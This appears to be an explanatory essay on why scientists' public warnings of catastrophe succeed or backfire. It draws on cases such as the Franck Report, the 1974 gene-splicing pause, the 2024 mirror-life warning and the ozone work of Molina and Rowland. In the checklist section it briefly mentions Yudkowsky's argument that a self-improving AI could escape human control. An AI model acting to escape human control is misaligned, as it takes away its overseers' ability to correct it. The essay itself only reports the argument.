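# When scientists publicly warn of catastrophe: what makes the warnings credible or makes them backfire

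## What counts as a scientist's warning of catastrophe, and how do we judge whether it worked?

A catastrophe warning is a public statement in which scientists tell people outside their field that a disaster affecting a large part of humanity is possible or likely. Physicists who had helped build the atomic bomb began the modern series of warnings in 1945. Since then scientists have warned of famine, the loss of the ozone layer, nuclear winter (a darkening and cooling of the planet by smoke from burning cities), climate change, pandemics, laboratory-made organisms and, most recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Some warnings helped bring about treaties, while others got the scientists ridiculed or made headlines for only a few weeks.

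The AI warning signed by the most leaders of the field is a single sentence, published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They compared AI with older dangers, and the warnings about those dangers are the best available guide to what such a statement can achieve.

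### Which statements count

The definition excludes private warnings, such as the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard told President Roosevelt that a single nuclear bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port. It also excludes the Franck Report of June 1945, which Chicago scientists from the US bomb programme sent to the government in secret. They foresaw a costly arms race and argued against a surprise attack on Japan. The same circle then went public, founding the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, whose first issue came out four months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki (Beard and Bronson, *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, 2023).

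Weather services issue warnings under much easier conditions than scientists who warn of catastrophe. *Connecting Warning with Decision and Action* (Scolobig, Potter and colleagues, 2022) describes weather alerts as intended to make each recipient aware enough of a danger to reduce its effects, for example by closing the shutters or leaving town. Within days, everyone knows whether the storm came, so the briefing note *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) can define a false alarm simply as a warning for an event that does not occur. Forecasters who issue hundreds of alerts also build up a record that anyone can check. A warning that nuclear war could darken the sky gives people no comparable way to protect themselves and no date by which to judge it, and the scientists have no earlier nuclear winters to cite.

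The line between warning and activism is less clear. The philosopher Bertrand Russell did both. In 1955 he, Einstein and other prominent scientists issued a manifesto that cited "the best authorities" for the claim that hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Russell later helped to set up the Committee of 100, a civil disobedience group, because newspapers were growing used to ordinary anti-nuclear campaigning and would certainly report mass law-breaking. The manifesto relied on its signatories' expertise, while the Committee relied on mass disruption that people could join without scientific training. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), on the dangers of pesticides, is close to the line because Carson had trained as a marine biologist but wrote the book as an independent author.

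Warnings also combine different kinds of claim. *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* (2019), a chapter in a book on warnings of war, distinguishes claims about knowledge, relevance and action. The ozone warning made all three: certain gases destroy ozone, the loss will expose people to more ultraviolet light, and manufacturers should stop releasing the gases. A chemist's expertise covers the first claim far better than the last, and much of the trouble scientists get into when they issue warnings starts with that gap.

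| Danger | Year, and who warned | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms race | 1945, founders of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* | International control of atomic energy |
| War with hydrogen bombs | 1955, Russell, Einstein and others | Governments to settle disputes without war |
| Mass famine | 1968, Paul Ehrlich, *The Population Bomb* | Population control |
| Economic and population collapse | 1972, *The Limits to Growth* | An end to growth in population and industrial output |
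| Ozone loss | 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland | An end to the release of CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators |
| Gene-spliced microbes | 1974, Paul Berg and colleagues | A voluntary pause in certain experiments |
| Influenza pandemic | 1976, US public health scientists | Vaccination of the whole US population |
| Nuclear winter | 1983, Carl Sagan and colleagues | Deep cuts in nuclear arsenals |
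| Climate change | 1988, James Hansen, before the US Congress | Recognition that people were already warming the planet; later, cuts in emissions |
| Human extinction through AI | 2023, signatories of the one-sentence statement | A global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war |
| Mirror life (bacteria built from mirror-image molecules) | 2024, an international group of biologists | That nobody create such bacteria |

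Several of these dates are debatable, because specialists have usually discussed a danger long before anyone draws lasting public attention to it. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the signal for action on CFCs to 1974 but acknowledges that some people see missed clues before then. Svante Arrhenius calculated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, and writers had discussed extinction by machines long before 2023.

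The right-hand column varies more than the left. Molina and Rowland wanted to end the release of one family of gases, while the AI signatories named no law, limit or experiment to stop. Meyer (2020), in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, advises experts to include recommendations that officials can act on today, but adds that experts can lose credibility by proposing something politically unthinkable.

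### Four ways to succeed or fail

Credibility is how far an audience thinks a speaker knows the subject and is telling the truth about it. The psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale separated these two parts, expertise and trustworthiness, in the early 1950s, and a warning can fail on either. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, went to the US Securities and Exchange Commission six times with calculations showing that Bernie Madoff's investment fund was a fraud. Richard Clarke, a former White House security official, told Big Think that the lawyers there could not follow the mathematics. Some early warnings about the coronavirus in the United States failed on trustworthiness. Meyer, a political scientist at King's College London, cites a *New York Times* investigation suggesting that officials discounted them because they suspected political bias about China. A clearer explanation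 might have helped Markopolos convince the commission, but it would have done little to persuade officials who doubted the motives behind the coronavirus warnings.

Whether a warning worked depends on which result one counts. It gets attention if people notice it, and belief if they come to think the danger is real. It may also raise or lower trust in the speaker, which matters because scientists usually need to speak again. Policy uptake is a change in a law, treaty, budget or official practice in the direction the scientists asked for. Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, draw similar distinctions when they ask why officials accept some warnings while others go "ignored, disbelieved or simply not acted upon".

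Gains on one count often come without gains on another:

- In 1992 about 1,700 leading scientists signed a "Warning to Humanity" on the environment. According to Kris Yotam's wiki, in *World Scientists' Warning to Humanity*, a second notice in 2017 drew 15,364 signatures and showed most of the trends still worsening. The warnings won attention and little uptake.
- Britain prepared for swine flu in 2009, the outbreak proved milder than expected, and critics accused the government of overreacting. There was uptake, followed by a loss of trust that, according to Meyer, many officials still remembered when the coronavirus arrived.
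- Meyer describes the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse as one of many experts content to be "heard and understood", which can bring attention and belief without any pressure to act.

A warning backfires when it lowers belief in the danger, trust in the speaker or willingness to act, compared with no warning at all. A warning that has no effect has failed, but it has not backfired. *Warning* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Behavioral Decision Making*, models how even an informative warning can make matters worse. A warning about texting while driving draws attention to texting, which is usually rewarding, and people who learn from experience give too little weight to rare accidents. Everyday habits are very different from global catastrophes, and a hazard such as ozone loss offers people no reward. The model might apply better to a technology that rewards its users and builders nearly every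 day but carries a rare risk of disaster, because warning people about the technology's power also advertises it.

### Why causes are hard to establish

With only eleven cases, we can find support for almost any theory. Suppose five factors might determine whether a warning works: whether the speakers were experts in the field, whether they spoke firmly, whether a cheap remedy existed, whether an industry opposed them, and whether the harm was already visible. These yes-or-no factors make 32 combinations, at least 21 of which are missing from the table, and for most outcomes several explanations fit equally well.

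The cases are also a biased sample, because people remember warnings that turned out dramatically right or wrong. The European Environment Agency ran into this problem in 2001 with its first collection of early warnings. The collection covered fourteen hazards, and in every case somebody had given an early warning and nobody had taken preventive action. The editors invited industry to send in examples of needless precaution and received none they thought suitable.

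In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner later looked for the missing examples. They collected 88 alleged cases of regulation against a nonexistent danger and accepted four: the 1976 US swine flu campaign, saccharin, food irradiation and Southern leaf corn blight. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled. They conclude that fear of false positives is misplaced. But their count depends heavily on their definition, which required actual regulation and later evidence showing with high confidence that the danger was absent. This excludes alarms that regulators rightly ignored, such as the supposed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer, so the count is a poor guide to how often people who raise alarms are mistaken.

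Even a single well-documented success has several possible causes. Beard and Bronson credit the Pugwash Conferences, meetings of scientists from both sides of the Cold War that grew out of the 1955 manifesto, with vital background work for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. But mass protests, public fear of fallout and the Cuban Missile Crisis also preceded the treaty. President Kennedy predicted that perhaps 25 countries would have nuclear weapons by the end of the 1970s, and only ten have ever built them. The scientists may have contributed to the difference, but so may alliances and pressure from the superpowers, and Kennedy may have guessed too high. It is hard to separate these explanations because we can't observe what would have happened if the physicists had kept quiet.

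Hindsight also distorts how we judge warnings. Scientific American's *The perils of hindsight judgment* traces research on the problem to the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who studied how events seem obvious once they have happened. According to King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019), Meyer began his research because he doubted the common claim that there had been plenty of good warnings before disasters such as the Rwandan genocide. After studying cases from Rwanda in 1994 to Crimea in 2014, he and his colleagues concluded that the literature overestimates how many warnings there were and underestimates how hard it is to warn persuasively. Many of the warnings they found were vague or hedged, and a sentence that reads like a clear alarm after the event may have been one cautious remark among hundreds.

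Experiments partly solve this problem, because researchers can randomly assign readers to different versions of a warning and measure what they believe and whom they trust. Researchers can't randomly assign which governments hear a warning about the ozone layer, so the evidence on how warnings affect belief and trust is much stronger than the evidence on their effect on policy.

### A checklist for Cassandras

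Officials have to decide whom to listen to without waiting for better data. Clarke, who had warned about al-Qaeda before the attacks of September 2001, and R. P. Eddy, head of a business intelligence firm, wrote *Warnings* (2017) to help them decide. They studied experts whom officials had ignored and who turned out to be right, including Ivor van Heerden, who modelled the flooding of New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina, and Markopolos. From these cases they built the "Cassandra coefficient", named after the Trojan princess who foresaw disasters but whom nobody believed.

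The checklist has 24 factors in four groups, and the user scores each group as high, medium, low or absent, according to The Washington Times' review, *Warnings* (2017). The first group concerns the danger: whether it has ever happened before, and whether it sounds outlandish or too big to contemplate. The second concerns the decision-makers, who may lack the training to follow the argument, have other plans, or each assume that someone else is responsible. The third group, which Clarke considers the most important, describes the person giving the warning as a recognised expert who works from data, feels personally responsible for sounding the alarm, and is often abrasive. The last group covers the critics, including whether they find fault with the data or dismiss the claim without examining it. At a 2017 event that MIT News reported in *Why we should welcome warnings*, Clarke added a practical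 test. Genuine Cassandras, he said, give their data to other experts and ask to be proved wrong.

Clarke and Eddy use their factors to inform human judgement. Garber (2017) notes in a review, *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, that they expressly reject an algorithmic formula. They examined seven possible future disasters, including pandemics, nuclear winter, rising seas and AI. For AI, their potential Cassandra was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long argued that a machine able to improve itself could escape human control. In *Book review* (2018), Bayesian Investor calls the portrait fairly good but points out that Clarke and Eddy overstate how many experts expected such an "intelligence explosion".

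The checklist's weakness is that Clarke and Eddy based it on past warnings that had come true. They could learn how often correct warners are data-driven experts, but not how often mistaken ones are. A trait helps to separate true warnings from false ones only if it is more common among the true ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one warning in a hundred is true, and that 90 per cent of correct warners and 30 per cent of mistaken ones fit the profile. Out of 10,000 warnings, 90 true ones and 2,970 false ones would pass the test, so a warner who passed would have about a 3 per cent chance of being right. That is three times the starting chance, and with millions of lives at stake it may well justify an investigation. But it is far below what Clarke claimed in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, where he described the people his method had picked out as "very likely to be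 right".

Many of the factors explain why officials ignore a warning but have no bearing on whether it is true. A crank's warning is also unprecedented, outlandish and unwelcome to busy people. The Washington Times' reviewer thought the score measured how likely a warning is to be accepted, whereas Clarke told Big Think that it helps to tell "who's right and who's Chicken Little". Bayesian Investor, a professional stock-picker, tried the checklist on the Madoff fraud, one of the book's own examples of a correct warning, and found that it would have given the warnings rather low priority. He also pointed out that thousands of competent people warn about some company every year, and that the book contains little about warnings that proved wrong, such as *The Population Bomb*.

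A fair test would count false alarms as well as correct warnings. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain that forecasters can reasonably make different trade-offs between the two. Their own programme sought a high hit rate with few false positives, while analysts worried about systemic collapse may accept many false positives to avoid missing a real threat. Clarke and Eddy propose a National Warning Office in the White House but never settle how many people whose warnings are wrong it should be prepared to hear out.

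Allan Mazur of Syracuse University started from a better sample of 31 public controversies over health and technology between 1948 and 1971, which an earlier researcher had collected before anyone knew how all of them would end. Resources' review, *True Warnings and False Alarms*, reports that Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. Valid warnings had more often begun as ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than as claims by a government agent or a citizens' group. They were also more likely to have appeared when the news was not already full of other health scares. How hard journalists or campaigners had pushed a story was unrelated to whether the warning was valid. These were health scares, most of them much smaller than anything in the table above, and the pattern describes likelihoods, so it can mislead in a particular case. Both signs would have counted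 against *Silent Spring*, because Carson worked outside any research institution and the public was already alarmed by tainted cranberries and thalidomide.

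## Are scientists believed when they warn about their own work?

Some scientists have warned about their own work, unlike Rachel Carson, who wrote about chemicals that other people made and sold. The physicists who warned of atomic war in 1945 had built the bomb, the biologists who asked for a pause in gene splicing in 1974 were among the first people able to do it, and several of those who warned of mirror bacteria in 2024 had held grants to create them. Few people doubted that these scientists knew the subject, but their motives were harder to read because we expect people with a stake in a technology to play down its dangers.

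### What a warning costs the person who gives it

People can be unusually persuasive when they argue against their own interest. In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams showed people an argument about the powers of the courts and attributed it to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal had little effect when he argued for weaker courts, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. In 1978 Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken tested a likely explanation, that listeners consider why a speaker is taking a position. If his background or his audience would explain it, they discount what he says, and if neither would, they tend to conclude that the facts convinced him.

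Acts can persuade in a similar way. A costly signal is an act that shows sincerity because someone who did not believe the claim would be unlikely to accept the loss it involves. The economist Michael Spence set out the logic in 1973 for job applicants who use a degree to show their ability. An act separates sincere speakers from insincere ones if the benefit of winning the audience's trust is greater than what the sincere would lose by the act, but smaller than what the insincere would lose. Giving up an experiment can meet this condition. A biologist who thinks an organism could kill millions doesn't much want to build it, so she loses little by stopping, whereas a colleague who thinks it harmless would be throwing away papers and grants.

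Suppose, for illustration, that 60 per cent of scientists who sincerely believe their warnings would give up such a project, and only 10 per cent of insincere ones would. If a scientist gives up the project, the odds that she is sincere rise sixfold. The odds that she is right about the biology rise much less, because sincere people make mistakes.

Some field evidence suggests that people are more persuasive when they act on their own advice. Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2018) studied a campaign to spread solar panels in 58 Connecticut towns, and found that volunteer organisers who had bought panels through the campaign recruited about 63 per cent more households than those who had not. Keener volunteers might both buy panels and work harder, but in follow-up experiments people also inferred that an organiser with panels really believed in them. Buying solar panels is very different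 from trying to prevent a catastrophe, though, and scientists' sacrifices are often invisible, unlike panels on a roof. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the bomb project in late 1944, after learning that Germany was not close to having a bomb, but he agreed not to tell his colleagues why, so hardly anyone knew his reason for leaving.

### The physicists and the bomb

On 1 June 1945 a committee advising President Truman concluded that the United States should use the atomic bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), when the news reached the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, a group led by the physicist James Franck formed its own committee. Ten days after the decision, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) told the government in *The Franck Report* that they did "not presume to speak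 authoritatively" on policy, but that they knew of a grave danger unknown to the rest of mankind.

The Franck Report considered how the United States might stay safe without an international agreement. Secrecy would fail because British, French and Russian scientists already understood the basic physics. Trying to corner the world's uranium would also fail, since a country as large as the Soviet Union almost certainly had some. Building more bombs than anyone else would not prevent a surprise attack, and might even tempt a weaker rival to strike first. The remaining options were international control or scattering American industry and the people of the big cities across the countryside. The report argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that international control required, so it proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives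 of the United Nations.

The Franck Report forecast the arms race well. It said other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. But the report underestimated how powerful the first bombs would be. It expected a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT in about ten years, and the first test, five weeks after the report, produced roughly that.

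Officials were not persuaded. Four physicists on the government's scientific panel, including Robert Oppenheimer, advised that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use of the bomb. Military censors blotted out parts of the report, including a full sentence from the passage explaining why people who had started the project were now reluctant to use the bomb. In July, Leo Szilard collected about 70 signatures on a petition asking Truman not to use it unless Japan had refused publicly stated surrender terms. The petition did not reach Truman before the bombing.

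After the war the physicists could speak openly. In January 1946 the chemist Harold Urey, who had led part of the bomb project, published "I'm a Frightened Man" in *Collier's*, a magazine with millions of readers. *One World or None*, a collection of essays by Urey, Oppenheimer, Einstein and others, followed in March and sold about 100,000 copies. Time's *World War III Preview* recounted that the Nobel laureate Irving Langmuir thought the Russians might have a bomb in three years. He scoffed at General Leslie Groves, the head of the American project, who had told a Senate committee that they would need 20 to 60. The Soviets tested a bomb in 1949, much closer to Langmuir's estimate than to Groves's. "We were never so sorry in our lives that we were so right," Urey said that year, in a remark that Time printed after the test.

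Some readers held it against these men that they had built the bomb. Spencer-Bragg, in *Are Scientists Inhuman?*, described a widespread feeling that scientists and politicians had worked together in secret, brought the public to the brink of destruction, and then announced that peace was up to the people. Other critics suspected showmanship. *"Liberal" Fifth Column* (1946), a *Partisan Review* article aimed more at liberal journalists than at scientists, complained that it was hard to tell the frightened from those "merely glad of an occasion to don the robes of prophecy".

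The physicists won a limited victory at home. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that many of them thought would leave atomic research under military control. Young scientists from the bomb laboratories went to Washington to lobby against it. Beard and Bronson explain that the federation they founded had its office there to be close to the people they hoped to sway. Congress passed a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon, and the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 put the programme under five civilian commissioners. But the Act also imposed severe secrecy, with the death penalty for the worst breaches, and the civilian commission went on to produce bombs in growing numbers.

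Efforts to put atomic energy under international control failed. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the deputy head of the State Department, endorsed a plan that Oppenheimer had helped to write. The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) proposed an international agency that would take over only the dangerous activities and leave other research as free as possible. Bernard Baruch, whom Truman chose to present the American proposal to the United Nations, added penalties that no great power could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first, and by the end of the year there was little hope of agreement.

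The same experts, with the same fears, got the civilian commission they asked for but not international control. Congress could create the commission without asking any other country. International control needed Stalin's consent, and it required Americans to share knowledge that, according to polls at the time, most of them wanted to keep.

The scientists had hoped that frightened people would demand international control. When control failed, the historian Paul Boyer argued in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985), the fear remained and made the public receptive to American nuclear superiority and a crusade against communism. The Franck Report suggests how this might happen. It warned that the Soviet Union would soon have bombs and that the advantage lay with whoever struck first. A reader who believed this and had given up on agreement would want a bigger arsenal. The report itself argued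 that if a race was inevitable, the United States should delay it to increase its lead. Urey went further in January 1950, four years after setting out to frighten the public, when he concluded unhappily that the United States should build the hydrogen bomb.

I would not call this a proven backfire. Boyer worked largely from the popular culture of the time, which shows how people talked about the bomb but not how many bombs the government would have built if the public had been calmer. The Soviet test alone gave Truman a reason to build more. But Boyer's evidence shows that people could accept every fact in the warning and still reach the opposite conclusion from the scientists about what to do.

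### The pause in gene splicing

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 researchers had found a much easier way to splice together genes from different organisms. The technique was called recombinant DNA, and many laboratories would soon be able to use it.

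In a July 1974 letter in *Science*, Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and joining the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. They acknowledged that the dangers were potential rather than demonstrated, and that the pause would delay worthwhile research. Researchers around the world appear to have complied, although no law required it.

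The following February about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They replaced the pause with a sliding scale of precautions, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. A few experiments remained off limits. In June 1976, less than two years after the letter, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the scheme into guidelines that bound the researchers it funded.

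The scientists lost control of the alarm they had raised. In the summer of 1976 Harvard was planning a laboratory for the riskier experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Mayor Alfred Vellucci held public hearings, at which Harvard biologists argued on both sides, and the city council imposed its own pause. It then appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse, an engineer and the head of a heating-oil company. After months of testimony the board recommended allowing the work with some safeguards beyond what the NIH required, and the city adopted its advice in February 1977.

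Some of the scientists came to regret the warning. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the Berg letter, but Zadeh recalls in *The Doomsday Organism* that he later complained of holding up research for "unknown and unquantifiable dangers" and said he would sooner swallow the altered laboratory bacteria than let a neighbour's dog lick him. Experiments also made the risks look smaller. The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut, and researchers who put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria found that the DNA was far less infectious in that form than the virus itself. The NIH began to loosen its rules in the late 1970s and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s.

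The pause was some evidence that the signatories were sincere, because they gave up research time while competing in one of the fastest-moving fields in science. But it lasted only about seven months for most of the experiments, and they could expect to start again. They also had a reason of their own to act early, because rules that biologists wrote for themselves were likely to be gentler than rules from Congress. Herbert Boyer, who had signed the letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

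Critics such as the historian Susan Wright and the legal scholar Sheila Jasanoff have objected that the discussion at Asilomar was too narrow. The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. That turned a broad question about who should decide how genetic engineering is used into a technical one about containment, which molecular biologists were best qualified to answer. Berg replied that the safety question was urgent, that the meeting lasted only a few days, and that a longer agenda would have prevented any agreement.

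I find the reply convincing about the agenda but less convincing about who attended. The residents on the Cambridge board mastered the safety question in a few months, so biologists had little reason to think that ordinary people couldn't handle it. But the residents reached nearly the same answer as the biologists, which suggests that self-interest had not badly distorted the biologists' view of the risk.

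### Mirror life

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves. Living things overwhelmingly use left-handed amino acids in their proteins and right-handed sugars in their DNA. Chemists can make reversed versions of some of these molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs because the body's enzymes have trouble breaking them down. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of reversed molecules. Nobody has made one, and most experts think it would take another 10 to 30 years.

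The fear is that nothing would stop a mirror bacterium from spreading. Immune systems, most antibiotics and the viruses that infect bacteria all depend on molecules that fit together, and they might not fit a mirror bacterium. Much of the food around it would also have the wrong handedness, but it could live on substances that have none, such as glycerol. Sebastian Oehm, a synthetic biologist, explained to Zadeh why slow growth would not make it safe. If bacteria divide at rate b and die at rate d, then N of them become N × e^((b − d)t) after time t. Ordinary bacteria divide quickly and die about as quickly, so their numbers stay roughly level. Mirror bacteria might divide slowly, but they would still multiply exponentially if hardly anything killed them.

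In December 2024 Oehm and 37 other scientists, including two Nobel laureates, set out the danger of mirror organisms in *Science*, alongside a 299-page technical report. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), they urged that nobody create such organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges" that these would not pose extraordinary dangers. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build one. They also asked other scientists to find mistakes in their analysis, which Richard Clarke looks for in a genuine Cassandra.

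Some of the scientists who warned about mirror life had wanted to build it themselves, including the biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay (Asimov Press, *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*). In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded about $4 million to a team that included Adamala for a project to "design, construct and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells" (Ireland 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). Adamala told Zadeh that nobody ordered her to stop and that she changed her mind gradually.

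Outsiders also contributed to the warning, however. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, by Ornes, reports that someone at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, had suggested looking into the danger. In 2019 the foundation began funding research on biosecurity, including mirror life, by Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Now called Coefficient Giving, it also supports the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which organises meetings on the subject. Zadeh points out that the foundation has ties to longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the distant future should weigh heavily in decisions now, which can make even very unlikely threats to humanity look urgent. That view might explain why the foundation looked for such a danger, but not why people who were already building mirror cells agreed with what it found.

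Oehm's statement is less clearly against his own interest than Adamala's was against hers, because he runs a company that works on mirror proteins. A ban on mirror bacteria that leaves mirror molecules alone would not hurt such a company, and might protect it from a wider ban. Oehm may well be right that molecules and bacteria need separate treatment, and WHO agrees that the molecules are not the main concern.

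The public hardly noticed the warning. Newspapers including *The New York Times* covered it on the day it appeared, and then the story faded. The bioethicist Laurie Zoloth told Zadeh that she was shocked "when it didn't stop the world". Even at a large synthetic biology fair in Paris the following October, most of the audience at a talk on mirror life had heard little or nothing about it.

Scientists and funders paid far more attention. By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for rules to prevent mirror life. Ireland links the call to a conference marking 50 years since Asilomar. Meetings followed at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, in Manchester, and at the US National Academies, which published the proceedings of its meeting as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Another meeting, co-hosted by universities in Arizona and Nevada, drew more than 125 people, according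 to *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025). Another international conference was due in Singapore in autumn 2026.

Official advice came quickly by the standards of such things:

- Several American funders have said that they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, according to Ireland. Britain's main public funder went less far and added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.
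- UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium.
- WHO published its advice in February 2026 and found "few foreseeable benefits" in mirror life beyond scientific curiosity and technical ambition.
- In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for a global forum to agree on red lines well before anyone could build such an organism.

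None of this is binding law. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary promises, which could prepare the way for stronger government action. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Ireland he was disappointed not to see even a moratorium on deliberate attempts to create mirror life, which seemed to him a simple request. In November 2026, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026) was still explaining the basic idea to officials who might be new to it.

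A moratorium might not hold. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and security at King's College London, reminded Zadeh of the NIH's three-year pause in funding for certain experiments on influenza and other viruses with pandemic potential. A burst of papers appeared when the NIH lifted the pause in 2017, which made her suspect that work had continued during it. She thinks funders and academic publishers are the people to persuade, because they can end a scientist's career.

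Some scientists question the danger. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, told Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage". David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, pointed out in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work, according to Ireland, but the evidence on the immune system is less certain. Researchers can test much of this on mirror molecules without making a mirror bacterium, and Fady's centre is offering grants for such tests.

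### Restraint or low stakes?

When scientists stop their own research and others stop too, the others may have been persuaded by their example, or it may have mattered more that few people were doing the research and nobody was making money from it. One way to separate these explanations is to compare individual requests rather than whole cases, because the same scientists often asked for several things and got only some of them.

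| Request | What the scientists gave up | Who else would lose by it | What they got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian control of US atomic energy, 1945–46 | Little at the time | The US Army | A law within a year of Hiroshima |
| International control, 1945–46 | Little at the time | The US and Soviet governments | No agreement |
| A pause in some gene splicing, 1974 | Months of work in a competitive field | A small number of other laboratories | Compliance, then rules for researchers funded by the NIH |
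| No mirror bacteria, 2024 | For some, a long-held research goal | Almost nobody | Refusals by funders, and advice from UN bodies |
| No mirror ribosomes, 2025–26 | Nothing more, in most cases | Laboratories that want to make mirror drugs | No agreement |

The physicists offer the weakest evidence that restraint makes scientists' warnings credible. They had finished the bomb by the time they went public, and few had given up anything to speak out, although Oppenheimer and the chemist Linus Pauling later suffered badly for their views. They still got a law through Congress. They were just as sincere when they asked for international control and failed to get it, so sincerity can't explain the different outcomes.

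Mirror life gives a cleaner comparison. A ribosome is the part of a cell that assembles proteins. A mirror ribosome could make mirror drugs much more cheaply, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror bacterium. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who also co-wrote the warning, told Zadeh that if somebody makes a mirror ribosome, "the 10-30 year timelines change". The consensus against making mirror bacteria does not extend to mirror ribosomes. Fady would prefer that nobody made them but could accept them if nobody ever put one in a cell. Oehm told BBC Science Focus that regulators should not draw the line "just before the final bad outcome", while Gérard Escher, an adviser to a Geneva foundation, argued for narrow red lines at a panel described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). The scientists who gave up mirror cells are as sincere about ribosomes as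 about bacteria, but they are now asking other people to give up something useful.

Gene splicing is the best evidence on the other side. The technique was clearly going to be enormously valuable, and researchers still stopped when eleven leaders of the field asked them to in a letter. But the leaders asked for a delay of only months, the biotechnology industry barely existed, and most American laboratories depended on the NIH for money. The same letter probably would not have worked ten years later, when companies were selling genetically engineered insulin.

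Two warnings about mirror life also allow a loose comparison. Scientists first warned about it in *Science* in 1992, when they wrote that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life. American, European and Chinese funders still went on to support steps towards mirror cells. By 2024, scientists who had received some of that money were among those giving the warning. Their involvement may be why the later warning had more effect, but the technology was also much closer by then, and the warning had a 299-page analysis and a foundation's support.

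I suspect that low stakes were the main reason, and that restraint mattered chiefly because the field was so small. When a handful of people are trying to build something and several of them stop, they remove much of the danger themselves, even if they persuade no one else. The research also loses experts who would otherwise have defended it. This doesn't happen in a large field, because a weapons laboratory can replace a physicist who leaves, and an AI company can replace a researcher who resigns in protest.

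The scientists who would now sacrifice the most by warning about mirror life are those like Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China who has spent a decade working towards a mirror ribosome. Zhu declined to speak to Zadeh but pointed to his September 2025 article in *Nature*, in which he warned against hasty bans.

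## Why did the ozone warning end in a treaty?

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, had to persuade other people to give up chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were useful and profitable, whereas some of the mirror-life biologists could remove the danger they warned of by giving up their own work. By 1972 companies were making about 800,000 tonnes a year of the two main CFCs, mostly for spray cans, refrigerators and foam. It took thirteen years to get a treaty, and the first version was only a partial solution.

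### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Only about three in every ten million molecules of air are ozone (Rowland, 2006, *Stratospheric ozone depletion*). Most of it is in the stratosphere, up to about 50 kilometres above the ground, where it absorbs the sun's most energetic ultraviolet light and weakens the remaining ultraviolet light that causes sunburn and skin cancer.

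CFCs reach the ozone because they are so stable:

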